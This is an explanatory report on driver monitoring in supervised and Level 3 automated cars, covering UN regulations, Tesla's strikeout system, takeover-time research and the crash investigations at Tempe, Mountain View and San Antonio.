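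UNECE defines a manoeuvre as a movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Driving straight on at a traffic light doesn't meet that definition, so these categories alone would not require the driver to confirm it.

The original 2024 text required hands on the wheel and left the detailed rules on system-initiated manoeuvres blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a first set of amendments allowed these manoeuvres and let cars operate without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. Governments adopted a second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives 2 October as the provisional start date for amendments from the forum's March session. On the same timetable, the June amendments would take effect around January 2027.

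*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), describes the second set. Cars will be able to start manoeuvres themselves with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all types of road, including city streets. In April 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) listed a further proposal to allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

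During the drafting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). That reply does not address whether there was evidence of safety. Norway welcomed the new version's stricter driver monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

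ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and that the driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does. The regulation's introduction acknowledges the first point, stating that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". The new rules therefore let drivers do less while relying on a check that cannot establish whether they are following what happens on the road.

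### The United States and China

The United States has no approval step like Europe's, so manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act once cars are on the road. ETSC points out that American manufacturers must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which can order recalls, whereas the EU has no central agency to do this. The United States therefore has a better system for learning from failures, although it sets fewer conditions in advance than Europe does.

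Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reported in November that NHTSA was investigating Teslas that ran red lights with Full Self-Driving on. The agency is asking, among other things, whether drivers had a warning or enough time to respond. States can also act on how companies describe their systems. Tesla added "Supervised" to the system's name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers.

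In January 2026, China was still developing a national standard corresponding to Regulation 171, according to its representative at the UN talks. It also has a draft mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but this does not cover Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* gives the draft's recommended start date as 1 July 2027, with a further 13 months for models already approved.

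### What Tesla asks of its drivers

Tesla has moved from checking drivers' hands to checking their eyes. An earlier edition of its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual page told drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.4* reported that version 12.4 of the software shifted most of the monitoring to the cabin camera and removed the regular prompts to nudge the wheel. Tesla also introduced "strikeouts" for drivers who stay distracted.

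A later edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, for European cars, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep their eyes on the road and their hands free to take over. They may not use handheld devices, and they cannot turn off the camera monitoring. If the camera can't see their hands and arms clearly, the car prompts them to turn the wheel slightly.

A driver who ignores several warnings gets a strikeout and loses the feature for the rest of the trip. If they do not start steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. After five strikeouts, the driver loses both Full Self-Driving and Autosteer for a week, although cruise control and the active safety features still work. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes an owner who lost access in October 2025 and still had to pay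 for the feature.

Tesla has since made the penalty easier to avoid. In September 2025, it began forgiving a strikeout after 3.5 days instead of seven, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025). A driver who got a strikeout every four days could now get about 90 a year without being suspended. Under the earlier rule, the same driver would have been suspended at the fifth strikeout, 16 days after the first.

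The system was also still letting some drivers fall asleep in late 2026. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported dozens of dangerous cases in the United States and Canada. We can't estimate how common the problem is from these reports without knowing the distance driven. According to the manual, the monitoring works through sunglasses and without a full view of the driver's eyes, but closed eyes may be harder to detect behind dark lenses.

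Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. The change did not alter the driver's duty to watch the road, and Tesla kept the old name in the United States.

### Whether warnings restore awareness

Drivers respond to reminders. Alongside its month-long study of Volvo drivers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Most responded within seconds, and their warnings escalated less often as they gained experience.

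But about half of the warnings came when the driver had a hand on the wheel and wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time to stop the warnings, which is a different skill from supervising. Gershon's "check behaviors" suggest that drivers can learn a similar habit with a camera-based system.

The Volvo test-track experiments are the clearest evidence that alerts can direct drivers' eyes to the road without restoring their awareness that they need to act. Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but did not prevent crashes among drivers who expected the car to brake.

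A driver who looks up after a warning also needs time to understand the scene. The minimum look under Regulation 171 is 200 milliseconds, which is long enough for about one fixation. A driver might see a red light in that time but could hardly judge whether the car was slowing for it.

Reminders may be more useful for detecting inattention than for correcting it. In the Volvo experiments, drivers who responded slowly to reminders were more likely to crash later. A car could treat a slow response as a sign of disengagement and slow down or require confirmation at the next junction.

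### False alarms, off switches and defeat devices

Drivers have less reason to heed a warning that is usually wrong. Suppose a driver looks down for too long once every 10 hours. If the system also gives one false alarm every 20 hours, two out of three warnings are correct. If it gives one false alarm every hour, one warning in 11 is correct.

The European Commission requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms but sets no maximum rate. Drivers may switch the distraction warning off, but it comes back on at the next start. This protects the next driver, but an owner whose face the camera reads badly has to switch the warning off on every trip. Drivers have no such choice with Level 2 assistance, which may become active only if the car can monitor them.

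Some drivers try to deceive the sensors, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. A camera is harder to fool than a torque sensor, but a driver can cover it. Under the EU distraction rule, the car must show a constant failure warning if the camera detects no light at all. According to InsideEVs, Tesla counts covering the cabin camera as a violation that can lead to a strike. Tesla also warns in its manual that it may permanently disable the driver-assistance feature for anyone who uses a defeat device. UNECE requires effective measures against foreseeable misuse.

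### A camera pointed at the driver's face

Many drivers may object to a camera that watches their face on every trip. The footage could show who was in the car, how tired they looked and what they were doing, and an insurer or a court might want any record of inattention.

The usual reply to privacy concerns is that a car can measure gaze without identifying the driver. Under the European Commission's rule, a distraction warning system may use camera images but may not identify anyone from them. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, within a closed loop. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12.4, cabin camera images stay in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing.

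A closed loop works well for a simple warning, which needs only the last few seconds of gaze. It works less well for a car that keeps a record of strikeouts, or whose owner has agreed to share footage. The ban on identification applies only to the distraction warning system, so general data protection law covers other functions that use the same camera. Discarding data also conflicts with safety research, because investigators would need some of it to find out why a driver missed a red light.

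### Sharing the steering

A car can give drivers something to do instead of warning them when they stop paying attention. In joint steering, also called haptic shared control, the driver and the car both turn the wheel, and the driver feels the car's intended path as a gentle force. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's survey of owners, drivers whose systems tolerated some manual steering reported more engaged habits, which suggests that this approach helps.

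*Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 32 people drove a simulator with different kinds of steering support. Some kinds guided the wheel continuously, and the others acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the lane centre. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, but drivers briefly steered worse when the researchers switched it off without warning. The support that acted only on larger errors had no such after-effect, presumably because drivers had still been doing most of the steering.

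Joint steering keeps drivers involved in lane keeping, which would help with a steering fault, but it gives them no particular reason to check a traffic light. Requiring hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes in the Volvo experiments, though holding a wheel that the car turns involves drivers less than joint steering does.

### Showing how reliable the system is

A car can also signal when it is having trouble driving itself, so that drivers know when to watch most closely. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested this in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013). In a simulator, 59 drivers rode through snow in an automated car, and one group saw a continuous display of how well the car could handle the conditions. On average, this group took control faster when necessary and trusted the car less than the other drivers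 did. They also spent more time looking away from the road.

That trade is attractive in a car whose driver is allowed to look away, but worrying for a supervising driver, because a display that shows high reliability in effect permits the driver to stop watching. It would also show high reliability when the system misread a light with high confidence, which is when the driver would most need to look up.

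### Training

The evidence on training is mostly discouraging. Telling drivers about a system's limits did not reduce mind-wandering in the Japanese experiment or prevent crashes in the Volvo experiment. Both experiments tested brief instructions, so practice at catching the car's mistakes might work better.

Carmakers mostly offer instructions. Tesla makes drivers watch a video and pass a short quiz before using Full Self-Driving, and they can retake the quiz if they get an answer wrong. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to publish free, plainly worded material on what their systems can and cannot do, but UNECE acknowledges it cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material.

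## Handing control back to the driver

A Level 3 car lets the driver read or play a game, but has to hand control back when it reaches a limit of the system. Most people start steering or braking within about three seconds of a takeover request. Understanding the traffic can take longer, and a few people need much more time than average, so designers have to plan for the slowest responses as well as typical ones.

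### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is nearing the slip road where its motorway-only feature reaches its limit, and the person is playing a game on a phone. A takeover then goes roughly like this:

1. The car issues a takeover request with a sound, a vibration or a message, and keeps driving.
2. The person looks up from the phone to the road.
3. They put the phone down and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
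4. They work out which lane they are in, what is around them, and that the slip road leads to a light that may be red.
5. They decide whether to brake, steer or carry on as before.
6. They make their first input and then steady the car.

The steps in taking back control overlap, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count this as the moment the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%, so takeover time doesn't include the time the driver then needs to steady the car.

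The time budget is the time between the takeover request and when the driver must be in control. Liang and colleagues define the takeover buffer as the time left in that budget after the driver's first input. If the buffer is negative, the car reaches its limit before that input, and nobody is driving in between.

### Quick hands, slow eyes

Some of the best evidence from ordinary roads comes from a study of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system, in which fourteen drivers each used a equipped Cadillac for a month. Over 5,514 miles, the system disengaged by itself 265 times, about once every 21 miles, for reasons such as roadworks or a sensor failure. Researchers analysed video of 187 of these events.

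Before the disengagement, the drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time, but about 1.5 seconds after it, most had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers who started with their hands off took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those already holding the wheel.

The drivers' share of glances at the road fell from 80% to 69%, while the share at the instrument cluster rose from 6% to 24%. Glances at the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 186 m. The drivers were probably trying to find out what the car was still doing. In 89% of cases it had stopped steering but was still controlling its speed, which drivers can easily misunderstand. With a clearer message, placed near their line of sight to the road, they might have looked at the cluster less.

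These drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, and Super Cruise kept the car centred in its lane until they steered. A driver who had been reading a book would have more to catch up on.

A fast takeover can also be a bad one. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, warn that short takeover times typically occur in emergencies, and cite experiments in which drivers who had little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time people take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. If so, that time is a poor measure of whether they have understood the situation.

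### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times, measured under different conditions, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

They also built a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions. Its baseline is an urgent takeover in a Level 3 car, with an audible request and a driver who is looking at a screen but not holding it.

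| Change from the baseline | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| The person has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| The person has to allow for other traffic | 2.58 s |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The person is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

In this model the effects multiply. Holding a device adds 26% to the takeover time and other traffic adds 20%, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would take about 3.25 seconds. A phone causes a longer delay than a fixed screen because the driver has to put it down, and moving the arms can take longer than noticing and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if a takeover might be urgent.

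Of the factors in the table, urgency has the largest effect on takeover time. Drivers with plenty of time check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over, so a longer takeover time may mean the driver is being more careful. The analysis found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions with caution.

Real takeovers could well be slower than these averages. People responded about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment, and most of the studies tested each person more than once, but an owner might go months between takeover requests. The averages also leave out people who never responded, and only five of the studies used a real car.

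Researchers have often given drivers a time budget of 7 seconds to take back control. Liang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, partly because drivers in the 2013 experiment that made the figure popular had poor situation awareness. The studies they compare recommend budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. One study tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h and recommended the longest. Its drivers made their first input after about 3 to 3.5 seconds whether they had 7, 11 or 15 seconds, so nearly all the extra time came after that input.

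If the time budget is very long, a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake the early takeover request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation.

### Seven seconds at 110 km/h

A car at 110 km/h covers 30.6 m every second, so it travels about 214 m in a 7-second time budget. Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks the lane at that distance, and the car holds its speed until the driver brakes.

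| Takeover time | Distance covered | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 83 m | 131 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 4 s | 122 m | 92 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 5 s | 153 m | 61 m | 7.6 m/s² |
| 6 s | 183 m | 31 m | 15 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide |

A driver with an average takeover time can stop fairly comfortably. One who needs 5 seconds has to make an emergency stop on a dry road, and one who needs 6 seconds can only steer round the obstacle or hit it, even though they met the 7-second deadline. A car that slows down as soon as it issues the takeover request would give all of them more room.

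In studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median because a few slow drivers raised the mean. Reaction times often follow a log-normal distribution. If individual takeover times did too, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, about one driver in 15 would need more than 5 seconds, one in 70 more than 7 seconds and one in 600 more than 10 seconds.

This is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues caution that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

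### When no request comes

When a Level 2 car misreads a red light, it issues no takeover request, so none of this timing applies. The time available to respond starts running out before the driver notices anything.

Suppose a driver travelling at 50 km/h needs 2 seconds to start braking after realising that the car is not going to stop. If they realise this 50 m before the line, they have to brake at 4.3 m/s². At 40 m they need 7.9 m/s², which is an emergency stop, and at 30 m they can no longer stop in time. A driver who expects the car to brake, like those who crashed in the Volvo experiments, may well wait that long.

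A Level 3 car can also fail without warning the driver, and its perception has to be good enough to work without human supervision. Experiments that begin with a takeover request measure how people handle failures the car can warn them about.

### Predicting whether the person is ready

If a car could estimate how ready the driver was to take over, it could issue the request earlier, slow down first or pause a game on its own screen. *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), from the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, describes two relevant simulator studies.

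In the first study, 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris while a simulated Level 3 car drove, and had to take over when the car reached its limits. The researchers recorded gaze, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. They then trained several models to predict how well people took over. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was most successful with data from the 11 seconds before the takeover.

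Skin conductance was the most useful measurement, followed by heart rate. Gaze may have mattered less because everyone was meant to be looking at the same game. Measuring skin conductance requires a sensor on the skin, however, and a person in a Level 3 car doesn't have to touch the wheel, so a carmaker would have to use something like a smartwatch.

The second study tested a way to help drivers during the takeover. When another vehicle was about to enter the blind spot, a red box appeared around the side mirror for 4 seconds. The box either flashed five times a second or stayed steady. Drivers with the flashing box were less likely to collide with a second hazard during the takeover. Only 12 people took part, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the approach addresses the right step, because it directs drivers' eyes to something they need to understand, whereas an ordinary request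 mainly gets them to take the wheel.

*It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel* (Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) examined 105 takeovers by 33 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The drivers supervised a Level 2 car at 70 mph and had to respond to takeover requests, the urgent ones only 3 or 4 seconds before a collision. To load the drivers' minds, the researchers had them listen to a stream of digits and repeat the second-to-last one. To imitate glances at a phone, they blocked the drivers' view with a grey screen for 3 seconds at a time. Some drivers faced both at once.

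Software trained on these data predicted reaction times with an average error of 0.28 seconds, or about 9 m of travel at that speed. The most influential input was whether the driver had advanced training, such as that given to police or ambulance drivers. The next was a measure of fatigue based on blinks. Driving experience, age and time spent looking at the road also helped. The AttenD buffer did not help, so the researchers dropped it. They had blocked the drivers' view on a fixed schedule, so the buffer may have differed little between drivers.

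Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that monitoring systems should adapt to the individual driver instead of applying the same gaze limits to everyone. Their results are preliminary, and some have a simpler possible explanation. Each driver contributed about three takeovers. If takeovers by the same person were in both the training and the test data, the software could have used age and experience to identify drivers from the training data. Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring systems, funded the work and supplied some of its authors.

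Eye movements may also show how absorbed a person is in something other than driving. *Study tracks attention levels of drivers using auto-pilot mode*, a summary by the British public research funder UKRI, describes two experiments in which University College London researchers had 42 people search a screen for target shapes. When a tone sounded, they had to stop searching and press a button as fast as they could. People took longer to respond when the search was harder, even though they knew the tone would come. During hard searches, their eyes rested longer on each spot and moved shorter distances, and software could use these patterns to identify which kind of search a person was doing.

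That would suit a Level 3 car, where the driver may be looking at a built-in screen and the car can track their gaze across it. But nobody in these experiments was in a car, and pressing a button requires none of the understanding that a takeover does. The software also identified how difficult the task was, which is only an indirect measure of readiness.

Gaze data adds less when software already has a lot of information about the road. In *Incorporating Gaze Behavior Using Joint Embedding with Scene Context*, Qiu, Busso and colleagues tried to predict when 28 people supervising a simulated Level 2 car would want to take over. The car drove through junctions with traffic lights and stop signs, and participants pressed a key when they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. The software achieved an AUC of 0.86 with gaze data and 0.84 without it.

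It also predicts what the driver intends, which is different from readiness. If the car misreads a red light, a low score could mean that the driver hasn't noticed anything wrong.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets conditions for approving Level 3 systems on motorways and similar roads. The original 2020 text covered keeping in lane at up to 60 km/h, and amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

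The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a predictable limit, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the limit even if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response, and must intensify the demand within 4 seconds.

If the person still does not take over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

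| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A map can show an exit 524 m away, but the car's sensors may not detect a fallen load at that distance. The regulation therefore requires the car to respond to sudden hazards with an emergency manoeuvre, without waiting for the driver.

The car must also check throughout the journey that the person can respond. They must be in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two separate signs that they are available in the last 30 seconds. Suitable signs include blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements and use of the controls. If it doesn't detect them, the car gives a warning and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. Under these checks, the person can read a book but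 can't sleep.

The regulation also partly addresses the risk that a driver takes the wheel without understanding the situation on the road. After a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors. A driver can still override the system by steering or braking firmly enough. The attentiveness check would detect someone who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but not someone who looks up without taking in the scene.

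### Level 3 cars in late 2026

The two German carmakers that sold Level 3 systems have given them up for now. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes this to high costs, including expensive laser sensors, and limited uses. BMW charged €6,000 for its Level 3 option, whereas its newer Level 2 package for the iX3 costs €1,450. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW also cited a lack of demand. Mercedes-Benz had extended sales of its system to California and Nevada in December 2023, according to Fortune (2024). It now plans to introduce a hands-free Level 2 system in the United States in spring 2027, DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

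China is moving the other way, though slowly. Xinhua (2025) reported in December that the government had approved two Level 3 models for public roads for the first time. Just Auto's *China approves first Level 3 autonomous driving vehicles* describes this as a pilot on designated roads before wider public use. Beijing issued its first special licence plates to only three cars, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China has since published the final text of its mandatory Level 3 and Level 4 standard, which keeps the draft's start date of 1 July 2027.

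Other carmakers have announced systems or begun road tests. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that General Motors plans to extend its "eyes-off" system from the Escalade IQ to large SUVs and pickups, without giving a date. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 cars in China, but the permit does not allow it to sell them (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). BYD announced its own test permit on 2 December (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*).

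| Car or maker | Highest Level 3 speed | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 7 Series | 60 km/h | Withdrawn with the April 2026 facelift | electrive |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS | 95 km/h | Shelved | heise |
| Changan | 50 km/h, in traffic jams | Approved for set roads in Chongqing | Xinhua |
| Arcfox | 80 km/h | Approved for designated roads | Xinhua |
| Volkswagen | Not announced | Road tests in Hefei; aims to be ready by 2027 | Lambert |
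| BYD | 120 km/h, in tests | Commercial use possible in 2028 | TechNode |
| General Motors | Not announced | Planned for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ | Walford |

### Whether to skip Level 3

Some engineers think carmakers should go straight from Level 2 to Level 4, because Level 3 lets drivers stop watching the road but requires them to take over in the situations that are hardest for the car. In the 2010s Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, tested a system that relied on people to take over, and abandoned it after the employees testing it stopped paying attention. Ford and Volvo also said they would skip Level 3. The evidence on takeover times gives some support for skipping it, since a few people respond very late and even prompt drivers may not understand the scene when they take over. Bainbridge's point about fading skills also applies, and a longer time budget does not restore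 a driver's lost skills.

Supporters of Level 3 reply that a good design doesn't depend on every driver responding. In the log-normal illustration, a 10-second budget is too short for about one takeover in 600. With an automatic stop, most of those cases would end with the car stopped and its hazard lights on. In June 2026, Zheng Yali of the Chinese engineering society SAE-China called Level 3 the necessary route to selling automated passenger cars on a large scale, according to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026).

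The reply is convincing for limits that the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway. The car can request a takeover early and, if the driver doesn't respond, stop before the slip road. The reply is weaker for sudden events, because a 10-second budget is useful only if the car can keep driving safely for those 10 seconds. Stopping in a live motorway lane is also dangerous, particularly at night or just beyond a bend.

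SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not guarantee a safe stop, so a carmaker that argues drivers can look away because the car will stop safely has to build more than the definition requires. The more reliably the car can stop somewhere safe without help, the less it depends on the driver and the closer it comes to Level 4. Much of the dispute is therefore about how reliable the automatic stop has to be before a carmaker may tell drivers they can look away.

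BMW and Mercedes-Benz reportedly dropped Level 3 because of cost, limited usefulness and weak demand, so handover safety does not seem to have been the reason. Neither company replaced it with Level 4. BMW went from a Level 3 system limited to 60 km/h to a hands-free Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h, in which the driver has to catch errors without any warning from the car. If slow driver takeovers are a reason to reject Level 3, they are at least as much of a concern with this Level 2 system.

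## What crashes show about failed supervision

When a supervising driver misses an error by the car, usually nobody finds out unless there is a crash. Investigators then try to establish what the driver was paying attention to and whether the car could have detected this. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does much of this work. It is an independent federal agency that can recommend changes but not order them.

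Investigators first work out how much time the driver had. They measure how far away an attentive driver could have seen the hazard and divide that distance by the car's speed. The computer that fires the airbags typically stores speed, steering and pedal use for about five seconds before the crash, which shows whether the driver reacted. Phone logs, gaze data and video can show what the driver was doing.

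### Tempe: a camera that nobody was watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber wanted the software to eventually drive without help, but during tests a paid operator sat at the wheel and did much the same job as a supervising driver. The timeline below combines the NTSB's findings with details from *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article about the crash.

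| Time before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a cyclist | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to steer round her as if she were standing still | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Looking down |
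| About 1 s | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert that the car is slowing | |
| 0.02 s | | Starts to steer left |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, it discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only make a collision less severe. During tests, the company switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which left the operator as the only safeguard.

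According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and had not been using either of her phones. Video of her looking down could not alone show whether this was true, because her job included reporting problems on a tablet. But phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and the video showed her looking towards where she had put the phone.

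The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her less hard. The car was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 72 km/h when its sensors first detected her. A driver who took 2 seconds to react and then braked at 6 m/s² would have needed about 74 m to stop. In the dark, a person might have seen her later than the sensors did, but there was some distance to spare.

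Uber's camera filmed the operator looking away for long periods throughout the trip, but nothing in the car responded. Managers could review the recordings afterwards but rarely did. A live monitor with a five-second limit would have warned her only about a second before impact, when she looked up anyway. It could have helped more by responding to her earlier long glances away from the road, before the pedestrian appeared.

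Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention live, and made Volvo's safety systems available during tests. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

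### Mountain View: hands as a stand-in for attention

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The car had been following another vehicle at about 105 km/h. According to the NTSB, when the car was 5.9 seconds and 171 m from the barrier, Autopilot steered left into the triangle of unused pavement between the highway and an exit lane. Two seconds later the software no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the car accelerated towards its set speed of 121 km/h. It gave no warning and did not brake, because its collision avoidance systems were not designed to detect that kind of barrier.

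As with the misread traffic light, the software did not detect its own mistake, so the driver had to notice it. According to the driver's phone logs, a strategy game was the frontmost app. The phone had used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute over the previous 11.5 minutes, about what an online game uses, compared with less than 1 kilobyte a minute while he slept. The NTSB could not establish whether he was holding the phone, but concluded that the game had probably distracted him.

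Autopilot had apparently made the same error on two of the driver's earlier commutes, one of them four days before the crash. Data from those trips showed it steering left in what seemed to be the same area. Both times, the driver had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. If he had responded as quickly on the day of the crash, he would have steered back nearly four seconds before impact.

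The car monitored him by measuring turning force on the steering wheel, and it detected none during the last six seconds. That was far too short to trigger a warning, because at that speed on a divided highway, with a vehicle ahead, Autopilot waited three minutes before giving its first visual alert. The car would travel about 5 km in that time. Autopilot had given two such alerts during the last 19 minutes of the trip. A driver could also reset the timer by using the turn signal or a button on the wheel.

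So the car had some evidence that the driver's hands were off the wheel, but none about where he was looking. The NTSB listed Autopilot's steering and the driver's lack of response as the probable cause, and ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Tesla later shortened the delay before hands-off warnings and updated the software that interprets the camera images. In 2017, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. The Drive reported that only Tesla had not replied, and that Elon Musk had called eye tracking "ineffective".

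The road also contributed to the death. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the state had not replaced it. NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived with a working cushion.

### San Antonio: attentive, according to the camera

Ford's BlueCruise monitors the driver's eyes, but in early 2024 two Mustang Mach-Es using it hands-free hit stationary cars at night, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

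In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, the Ford was travelling at 120 km/h when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight and lit, and the driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds before the crash. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 105 km/h, because it might brake for a sign or bridge it mistook for a car. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic braking did not activate either. The module meant to store the sensor data failed to record the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda.

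The driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. NTSB recovered a record of where he looked in the last five seconds before the crash. The table also shows how the AttenD algorithm, which uses a two-second buffer, would have assessed those glances if the buffer had been full at the start of the five seconds.

| Time before impact | Where he looked | AttenD buffer at the end |
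|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 s | Screen | 0.6 s |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Road | 1.0 s |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Screen | Empty from 2.2 s before impact |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Screen | Empty |
| 0.2–0 s | Road | 0.2 s |

Ford's software classed the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It gave a warning only after a driver looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. His longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, well short of the limit.

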